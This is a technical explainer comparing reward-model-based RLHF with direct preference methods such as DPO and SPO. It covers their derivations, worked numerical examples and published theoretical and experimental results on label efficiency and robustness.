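# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with and without a learned reward model: sample efficiency and robustness

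## What does it mean to learn from preferences with or without a reward model?

Methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a machine-learning model on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use them late in the training of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have also used them on simulated robots and video-game players. The best-known method has two stages. First, a separate network, the reward model, learns to give any output a score that agrees with the human judgments. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the main model until its outputs score well. A second group of methods omits the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. Researchers disagree about which group needs less human labelling and which is more robust, partly because they use the same words for different things.

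Raters find it hard to score an answer accurately but much easier to pick the better of two, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues observe in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for RLHF. Comparisons also work on tasks for which nobody can define a score or give a demonstration. Few people could steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback.

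### Policies, preference pairs and scores

The policy is the model being trained. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. For a language model, the prompt is the user's text and the response is the answer. For a robot, the policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a rater compares stretches of behaviour, called trajectories. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In formulas, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers.

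Raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so theorists treat labels as random. Dong and colleagues define a preference oracle as a function from a prompt and two responses to the probability that a rater prefers the first. Each label is one draw with that probability. The definition doesn't involve scores, and it allows raters to usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Scores enter with an extra assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

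$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is a scalar reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change them. And because scalar rewards always put responses in a consistent order, no choice of $r$ can reproduce the cycle of A, B and C.

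### The two stages

Stage one fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. Developers usually start from the language model itself, take off the last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and put on a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

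This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's, and it is largest for pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin.

In stage two the policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises its expected reward minus a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

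The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It equals the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses generated by the policy, so in effect each response's score is reduced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy loses about 0.23 points. This penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only on outputs resembling its training data, and a policy that drifts far from the reference policy can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

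Developers use reinforcement learning because a response is a series of discrete word choices, which the gradient of the score cannot pass through. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), slightly raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. No human takes part in this loop, so a modest number of labels can steer training on a very large number of generated responses. This was the original reason for having a reward model. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to use people directly as the reward function for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

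In their own set-up, three processes ran at the same time rather than in two separate stages. The policy acted in a simulator and improved against the current reward estimate. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The reward network kept refitting to all the comparisons so far, so human feedback kept pace with the policy as it changed. Later work on language models separated the stages, though not always. Dong and colleagues report that the Claude and Llama 2 projects still collected new comparisons in rounds.

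### Training on the comparisons themselves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the loss of stage one and drops the network that stage one trains. In the place of $r_\phi$ it uses a quantity that anyone can compute from the policy, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

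$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. Minimising the loss widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each stored response under the policy and under the reference policy. The policy generates no responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the two-stage objective by a change of variables, so under ideal conditions the two methods have the same optimum.

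Online direct methods have roots in the dueling bandit, a problem Yue and Joachims described in 2009. A system tries two options, such as two rankings of search results, and learns only which one won. Later theorists gave the problem a goal that needs no scores, which is to find a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Dudík and colleagues called this a von Neumann winner in 2015, but social choice theorists had known it since the 1960s and call it the minimax winner. The standard way to find one was to train two policies against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy is enough. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), rewards each sample by its win rate against other samples from the same policy, then trains the policy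 on those rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | Reward model plus online reinforcement learning | Offline direct method | Online direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Two-stage RLHF with PPO | DPO | SPO |
| Origin | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Swamy and colleagues, 2024, after dueling bandits (2009) |
| Responses used to train the policy | Fresh samples from the policy | Fixed dataset | Fresh samples from the policy |
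| Training signal | Score from a learned network | Label stored with each pair | Win rate against the policy's other samples |
| New comparisons during policy training | None, unless the reward model gets updates | None | Many |
| Assumes one underlying reward | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row shows why Swamy and colleagues classify DPO as "reward-based", even though its main selling point is that it needs no reward model. The DPO loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, so DPO, like a reward model, cannot represent a cycle of preferences. "Without a reward model" can therefore mean either that the method trains no separate scoring network, which is true of both DPO and SPO, or that it does not assume scores exist at all, which is true of SPO but not DPO.

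### What does the judging instead

A method without a reward model can still depend on another learned model to compare responses. SPO needs a preference for every pair of samples it compares, which Swamy and colleagues say can come from a person in the loop, a preference model trained on a dataset of comparisons, or a large language model prompted to compare two outputs. Asking a person is slow and expensive. A preference model is a trained network much like a reward model, but it takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better, whereas a reward model takes one response and outputs a score.

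Dong and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same mixture of open datasets. For the preference model, they put the prompt and both responses into a single text, randomised the order of the responses so that position would carry no information, and trained the model to produce the letter A or B. The relative probability of the two letters is the predicted preference. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, the preference model scored 98.3% on ordinary chat and the reward model 99.4%. On reasoning, the preference model scored 94.7% and the reward model 86.4%. The same Llama model, prompted to judge the responses but not trained on comparisons, scored 73.5% on reasoning.

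A preference model can judge better than a reward model, but it also needs a labelled dataset and a training run. A developer who has a fixed set of human comparisons and chooses SPO therefore replaces one learned network with another. The new network doesn't have to rank all outputs on a single scale, but the method isn't obviously simpler. In SPO's published experiments, a program computed each preference from the simulator's true reward or from a rule that the experimenters had written. The experiments didn't use a trained judge, so they can't show how SPO performs with one that makes systematic mistakes.

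### Two procedures with the name online DPO

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, often between responses that other models wrote. Online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy. These pairs need labels, which published methods get in different ways.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, get preferences from another language model. At each training step, the policy produces two responses to a prompt, the other model is prompted to pick one, and the policy is updated on the resulting pair with the DPO loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists IPO, which uses a squared penalty, and SLiC, which uses a hinge-shaped one, as alternatives to DPO in the same procedure.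 The procedure uses no scalar reward model, so it is a direct method if we set aside how the judge was trained.

The other procedure uses a reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries, drew 25 responses per prompt from the policy, ranked them by score, and gave DPO the top one as winner and the bottom one as loser. This keeps all of stage one and only replaces PPO with DPO in stage two. Much of what practitioners call online DPO is a hybrid of this kind. Dong and colleagues explain that open-source projects cannot afford to have people label every new batch, so they use a learned model instead.

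Theory papers also study a variant that hardly anyone runs. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO with labels drawn from the true human preference distribution, as if a rater were available throughout training.

Interpreting a result requires knowing who or what supplied the preference labels. Swamy and colleagues (2025) found that their online DPO beat offline DPO even though both started from the same human comparisons. The online version added only a reward model and the samples it ranked, so the result is closer to evidence for using a reward model than against it. A reader who assumes online DPO is reward-free would draw the opposite conclusion.

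### Counting labels and counting samples

"Sample efficiency" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to label efficiency, which means needing few human preference labels to reach a given quality, or to rollout efficiency, which means needing few sampled responses or simulator steps to reach it. A rollout is one run of the policy, which produces one complete response or trajectory.

The amount of human feedback and the amount of interaction with the environment can differ by orders of magnitude within a single experiment. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their policy's interactions with its environment. Their robot tasks used 700 human comparisons each, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, or about 35 to 58 minutes per task. By contrast, an Atari game can require thousands of hours of simulated play. The human time needed for each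 label also varies. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories; Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

DPO sits at one extreme, because its only cost in samples is the dataset, and it generates no rollouts in training. The hybrid form of online DPO from 2025 generates 25 responses for every prompt and asks for no new human labels. SPO is at the far end in its appetite for comparisons. In its practical version each new trajectory meets a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100 of them, and every meeting requires a verdict. A program supplies those verdicts for free. People working at the pace of Christiano's contractors, who watched only one or two seconds at a time, would spend between half a minute and eight minutes on a single rollout. (For language models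 the queue doesn't work, since responses to different prompts are not comparable, and SPO has to sample several responses to each prompt instead.)

### Robust against what?

"Robust" has even more meanings. Often it refers to how well a method handles unfamiliar outputs. Training changes a policy greatly. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work in which responses had become, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. A dataset has good coverage if it contains the kinds of response that the trained policy will produce, and a fixed dataset may well lack coverage when the policy shifts that much. The policy can then make a small mistake, land in a situation that its data never included, and make a larger mistake, which is called compounding error. Reward models have a similar problem called over-optimisation, where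 the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Preference labels can be noisy or contradictory, and a method that handles one problem well may handle the other badly. Christiano and colleagues made a crude allowance for noise in their reward model by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Random noise of this kind averages out over enough data, but contradictory preferences do not. If three groups of raters each hold a consistent ranking but the rankings differ, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and more labels will only confirm the cycle. SPO is designed to handle cycles, but when Swamy and colleagues (2024) flipped labels at random, it did noticeably worse than a reward model in some environments, presumably because it had no fitted model to smooth out the noise.

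Misspecification occurs when the true reward, or the best policy, lies outside what the chosen network can represent. According to Shi and colleagues, a reward model that is too small harms two-stage RLHF but does not affect DPO, while a policy network that is too small harms DPO more than two-stage RLHF. They credit Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, with observing that the best policy may be more complicated than the reward behind it. In practice, the two networks often differ in size. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

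Some authors use "robustness" to mean whether training works at all without weeks of tuning. PPO has a reputation for being sensitive to settings and coding details, and training two policies against each other is reputed to be even more sensitive. DPO is widely thought to be the easiest of the three to run because it uses a plain classification loss.

### Two claims about efficiency

Studies appear to disagree about whether learning is more efficient with or without a reward model. Swamy and colleagues (2024) report that SPO learns significantly more efficiently than reward-model methods on simulated control tasks. Shi and colleagues report that reward models are more efficient. They construct a task in which only a few features drive the reward and prove that fitting a reward model there takes far fewer comparisons than DPO. They also train a small language model, GPT-2 Large, on 1,000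 to 9,000 preference pairs, and the reward model again does better as the amount of data shrinks. The 2025 paper on online DPO, which has the same first author as the SPO paper, also favours reward models.

These claims compare different methods. The SPO experiments compared SPO with a reward model that was retrained on new preference data throughout the run. This is a much stronger baseline than the usual reward model, which developers fit once and freeze. Those experiments did not include DPO. Shi and colleagues found that DPO performed worse when learning from a fixed dataset, but they did not study SPO.

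The SPO experiments also measure how fast the policy improves in the simulator when comparisons are easy to obtain, whereas Shi and colleagues count only preference labels. In the SPO experiments, both methods could query the programmed judge online. Query efficiency was not the paper's focus, according to a footnote, and the experiments left out well-known ways of saving labels, such as picking the most informative pairs to ask about. Even by the paper's own measure, on tasks with a single true reward, SPO beat the reward model in some cases and only matched it in others.

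So both findings can be correct. Learning a reward model may only slow the policy's training when preference labels take no human effort, but it may be well worth the delay when a rater has to spend time on each label. Neither paper compares SPO with a reward model using the same fixed number of human labels, which would test the two claims directly against each other.

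## When do the two routes lead to the same policy?

Two methods' label needs are easiest to compare when both lead to the same policy. Two-stage RLHF and DPO do so only with unlimited comparisons, perfect training and networks that can represent any function. Real networks can't represent every function, and the outcome then depends on whether this limits the reward model or the policy. The theory on this question mostly assumes unlimited labels and sampling, so it doesn't address how efficiently the methods use either.

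### Deriving the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The solution has a closed form, which researchers knew before DPO. It multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

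The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that $\pi^*$ is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression into the objective makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

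The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Every other policy falls short of the best value by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

For a language model this closed form is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Two-stage RLHF therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the equation for the reward offers a way around the sum. Two responses to the same prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it drops out of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

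$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable $\pi_\theta$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded labels gives the DPO loss. The same cancellation occurs when raters rank more than two responses, under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

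### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| $y_3$ | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z\approx2.79$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. Each log-ratio is its reward minus $\log Z\approx1.03$, so the log-ratios are one point apart, just as the rewards are. The chance that a rater prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$ is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, whether computed from the rewards or from the log-ratios.

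The optimal policy scores about 1.03 on the penalised objective, against 0.70 for the reference policy. Always answering $y_3$ would get the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of $\log 5\approx1.61$, for a score of 0.39. A smaller $\beta$ makes the optimal policy put more probability on the highest-reward answer. At $\beta=0.5$, the three probabilities become roughly 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

DPO solves the same problem by fitting the log-ratios directly to the comparisons. With enough comparisons, we can infer that the log-ratio of $y_2$ should be one point above that of $y_1$, and that of $y_3$ one point above that of $y_2$. Only one set of probabilities has those gaps and also adds up to one. A language model's output probabilities always add up to one, so there is no need to compute $Z$.

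Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. They prove that every Bradley-Terry reward function has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one with $Z(x)=1$. In the example, the last column of the table gives this equivalent reward. A policy trained in place of a reward model can therefore express every pattern of preferences that the reward model could, provided the policy can be any distribution.

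### Equivalence for limited networks

No real network can represent every distribution. A network's policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies it can represent across all settings of its weights, and a reward model's reward class is the corresponding set of reward functions. Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that two-stage RLHF and direct training can still produce the same policy if the two classes match.

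Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness. A policy's log-probability for a response can serve as a reward, so each policy class defines a set of rewards. If the reward class is exactly that set, and training finds the exact optimum at every stage, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. This is because both methods begin with the same logistic regression over the same functions. The best-fitting reward is the log-probability of some policy in $\Pi$, and optimising against that reward recovers the policy.

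The result holds for any preference dataset, no matter how small or how poor its coverage. However, many rewards may fit a small dataset equally well, so two procedures with the same set of solutions can still reach different ones.

A second theorem restores the reference policy and needs an extra condition, called realisability. Of all possible policies, the ones that best fit the comparisons, with and without the reference policy in the loss, must lie in $\Pi$. This is needed because the optimal policy is now the reference policy multiplied by an exponentiated reward, and a network might be able to represent the reference policy and the reward separately but not this product.

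The reward model and policy classes often nearly match in practice. Developers commonly start both models from the same checkpoint, but the reward model scores a finished response as a whole, whereas the policy's log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens (words or fragments of words). Two networks of the same size and design can therefore differ in what they fail to represent.

### Why a reward model can only lose information

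There is also a general argument against learning a reward model first. Only the comparisons carry information about what raters want. The reward model is computed from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores and samples that the policy generates at random, without any further information about the raters. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, establishes that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Swamy and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy cannot make up for any information lost in fitting the reward model.

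The argument is correct, but it only limits what an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could extract from the data. Gradient descent on a particular network may extract much less. The argument also assumes that both methods start from the same labels, so it doesn't apply to a reward model trained on additional comparisons or updated with new ones during the run. Swamy and colleagues present it as a puzzle because two-stage methods often do better in practice, and they explain the difference by how hard each network's task is to learn.

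### What happens when a network is too weak

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the networks are expressive enough, but still assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They grade each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. Their results depend on whether the policy class contains the optimal policy and whether the reward class contains the true reward.

| Policy class | Reward class | Result |
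|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both methods reach the optimal policy |
| Too weak | Adequate | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO, offline or online, can do worse |
| Adequate | Too weak | DPO reaches the optimal policy; two-stage RLHF can do worse |
| Too weak | Too weak | With matching classes, two-stage RLHF and offline DPO tie and online DPO can beat both; otherwise either can win |

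The reasons are easier to see from the direction in which each method moves the policy. Let $\Delta r^*$ be the true difference in reward between two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ be the difference in implicit reward, and let $g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$, the direction that makes $y$ more likely relative to $y'$. Reinforcement learning on the true reward follows

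$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,g\big]$$

while DPO follows

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta))\,g\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the pairs come from. Reinforcement learning corrects errors in reward on the policy's own samples. DPO corrects errors in predicted preference probability, on whatever pairs it receives.

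If both classes are adequate, the policy can make $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ equal $\Delta r^*$ for every pair. Both expressions are then zero at the same policy, wherever the pairs come from, as long as they cover every response. The methods can still reach that policy by different paths. DPO's correction is weak for pairs with a large reward gap, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A sampling scheme called PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the true objective, but the approximation gets worse as rewards grow. Reward gaps of 12 and 24 both produce almost unanimous labels, so their label probabilities are nearly the same.

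### A policy class that is too weak

For this case Shi and colleagues construct a problem with three responses. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy chooses each response a third of the time, and $\beta=1$. The policy class is restricted so that the log-probability of C always lies halfway between those of A and B, which can differ by at most 4. No policy in the class can therefore favour both A and B over C, and the only way to make C rare is to favour one of the good responses and make the other even rarer than C.

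Two-stage RLHF makes that trade because its accurate reward model lets the second stage pick the highest-value policy in the class. That policy puts about 87% of its probability on one good response, under 2% on the other and 12% on C. It scores about 9.9 on the true objective, against 8.0 for the reference policy.

Offline DPO stays at the reference policy. Raters are evenly split between A and B, so the loss penalises any gap between them. Raters also prefer A and B equally strongly over C, which pulls the policy towards A and B with equal force. These pulls cancel, so a third of the answers are still bad. Increasing the reward for A and B or reducing $\beta$ doesn't help.

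Even plentiful fresh samples with true labels do not fix this. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with PILAF ends up at the same uniform policy. New samples change how often each pair appears, but the loss still measures errors in predicted preferences rather than the quality of the policy's responses. A policy that strongly favours A implies that raters would choose A over B 98% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. This is a large error under the DPO loss, but it does almost no harm to the person using the model, because A and B are equally good.

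### A reward class that is too weak

The result reverses when the flaw is in the reward model instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit to the labels then gives all three responses the same score, so the second stage leaves the policy at the reference. The labels contained clear evidence that C was bad, but fitting the reward model discarded it, as the data-processing argument allows. DPO doesn't use this reward model, so it recovers the optimal policy. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, DPO scores about 0.96 and two-stage RLHF about 0.67.

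Shi and colleagues think that weak policies are the more common problem in practice, because a policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model only needs to judge finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each step it needs to know how good the possible endings are. For an unfinished response $y_{\le t}$, the quantity it has to learn is

$$q^*(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta}\big]$$

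where $s$ is the next token, and $q^*$ equals the true reward once the response is complete. Even a simple reward becomes complicated here, because the formula mixes it with everything the reference policy might write next. This would explain why developers can often manage with a small reward model but not with a small policy. It is an argument about what is likely, and a simple enough $q^*$ would be an exception. The same complication lies behind the paper's separate result that DPO needs more labels.

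### Both classes too weak

Two-stage RLHF and offline DPO make the same errors when their reward and policy classes match. Shi and colleagues define the classes as matching when the reward class is exactly the set of implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for policies $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Under this definition, the equivalence doesn't require the realisability condition, because both methods fit the same imperfect reward and the DPO policy is by construction the best policy for its own implicit reward.

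Online DPO can do better because it trains on pairs drawn from the current policy, so errors on pairs the policy rarely draws matter less. In the paper's example, the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and the class has the same flaw as before, with C always halfway between A and B. Making A more likely therefore pushes B below C, which contradicts the labels that prefer B to C. Offline, a third of all pairs with two different responses are B against C, and these pairs keep the policy at roughly 59% A, 13% B and 28% C. Online, the policy draws B against C less often as it shifts towards A, until they make up under 2% of such pairs. All the other pairs include A, and the labels prefer it, so the policy moves to the edge of its class, at 87% A, and its score on the true objective rises from about 15.6 to about 20.3.

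This was impossible in the earlier example because A and B were tied, so pairs of A and B pulled the policy back. Online sampling therefore helps when the best response also wins its comparisons clearly. The setup also favours online DPO, which receives true preference labels for new pairs throughout training, while the reward model is not updated after stage one. Refitting the reward model to new comparisons might give a similar benefit.

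If the reward model and policy classes don't match, neither method is always better. In one construction, the only reward available to the reward model scores A slightly above B, although the two are equally good. This error happens to break the tie that leaves DPO stuck, and two-stage RLHF wins by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, the reward model has a larger class than the policy, and RLHF loses by about five millionths of a reward point because its learned reward exaggerates how much better the good responses are. These examples show that either method can win, but not how often or by how much.

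### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues checked the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired chatbot answers labeled for overall quality and safety. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness, also built on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward.

The researchers used the true reward itself as the adequate reward model. For the weak one, they added a scoring layer to the fine-tuned language model and trained only that layer and the network's last block on the dataset's safety labels. They trained all the weights of the adequate policy but froze the first half of the weak policy's blocks. They used 10,000 prompts for training and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

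The plotted results agree with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weak and the true reward was used. DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was adequate or weak. The researchers attribute DPO's advantage when both were weak to the reward model being weaker than the policy. When the policy and reward model were both adequate, they multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage at the largest scale.

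In all of these tests, DPO was run online, with exact preference probabilities computed from the true reward. For stability, the researchers ran RLHF without PPO, instead training the policy to match differences in reward between pairs of its own samples. When the reward model was perfect, the two methods therefore had the same source of samples and equivalent information about them, and differed mainly in whether they matched rewards or preference probabilities. This makes the weak-policy experiment a clean test of the theory, but it doesn't show how PPO would have performed.

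The weak-reward experiment is much harder to interpret. The weak reward model had fewer trainable weights, but it also learned from a finite dataset whose labels didn't come from the true reward, while online DPO got its labels directly from the true reward. Any of these disadvantages could have made RLHF perform worse, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Freezing half the blocks is also only a proxy for a policy class that lacks the optimal policy, since nobody knows what the optimal policy looks like for a real language model.

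Shi and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power kept their models small, and they list larger published comparisons, on Llama, Tulu 2 and Pythia models, that fit their predictions. Their list also includes the original DPO paper's experiment on film reviews, as a case of DPO winning because the reward model was weak, but this example fits badly. In that experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO beat PPO with a learned reward model, but it also beat PPO with the classifier's true scores, which involved no learned reward model. The likelier explanation is therefore that PPO failed to optimise its own objective.

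## How many human comparisons does each route need?

With a fixed dataset, two-stage RLHF and DPO both fit a logistic regression to the same labels, so any difference in label efficiency must come from the function each one fits. There is a good argument that a reward model has the easier function to learn. However, the proofs of an advantage cover only special cases, and the most direct experiment used a small model and stopped before training the policy.

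### The value of an unfinished response

A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to predict how each unfinished response is likely to turn out.

Suppose responses have two words and $\beta=1$. Only the second word affects the reward. A good one earns 2 points and a bad one earns 0. The reference policy writes a good second word 50% of the time after the first word A and 10% of the time after B. A reward model only has to learn that good second words are worth 2 points. The optimal policy must also favour A over B, even though the first word earns nothing. By the recursive formula for $q^*$ in the previous section, A is worth $\log(0.5e^2+0.5)\approx1.43$ and B is worth $\log(0.1e^2+0.9)\approx0.49$. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the optimal policy chooses A about 72% of the time.

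If the reference policy wrote good second words equally often after A and B, the two first words would have the same value, even if the raters' preferences were unchanged. Shi and colleagues call the burden of learning these values the curse of the value function. Two-stage RLHF must also teach its policy these values, but it does so in the second stage, using generated responses and no further labels.

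Shi and colleagues note that if the policy assigns probabilities to whole responses at once, and both the reward and the policy are linear in the same features of the response, then the reward model and DPO have the same optimal weights and need the same number of labels. A proof that DPO needs more labels with equally large models therefore has to use the fact that language models write one token at a time.

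### Bounds for linear rewards

An earlier comparison did not use this fact. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from the normalising term. Both classes are adequate, $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, and an oracle solves every optimisation problem exactly. They measure how much true reward the final policy loses compared with the best possible policy, without subtracting a KL penalty. If we leave out constants, coverage factors and a term caused by the penalty in training, the losses are

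$$\text{two-stage RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Two-stage RLHF has the smaller bound when the reward has far fewer dimensions than the policy. Nika and colleagues expect this to be more common in problems with many successive states, some of which they also analyze. If both dimensions equal $d$, DPO has the smaller bound once the number of comparisons, $n$, exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which is 100 comparisons per feature at $\beta=0.1$. In DPO, $\beta$ can also be adjusted to the amount of data. Setting it to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ turns DPO's bound into $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two methods' bounds then differ only in their dimensions.

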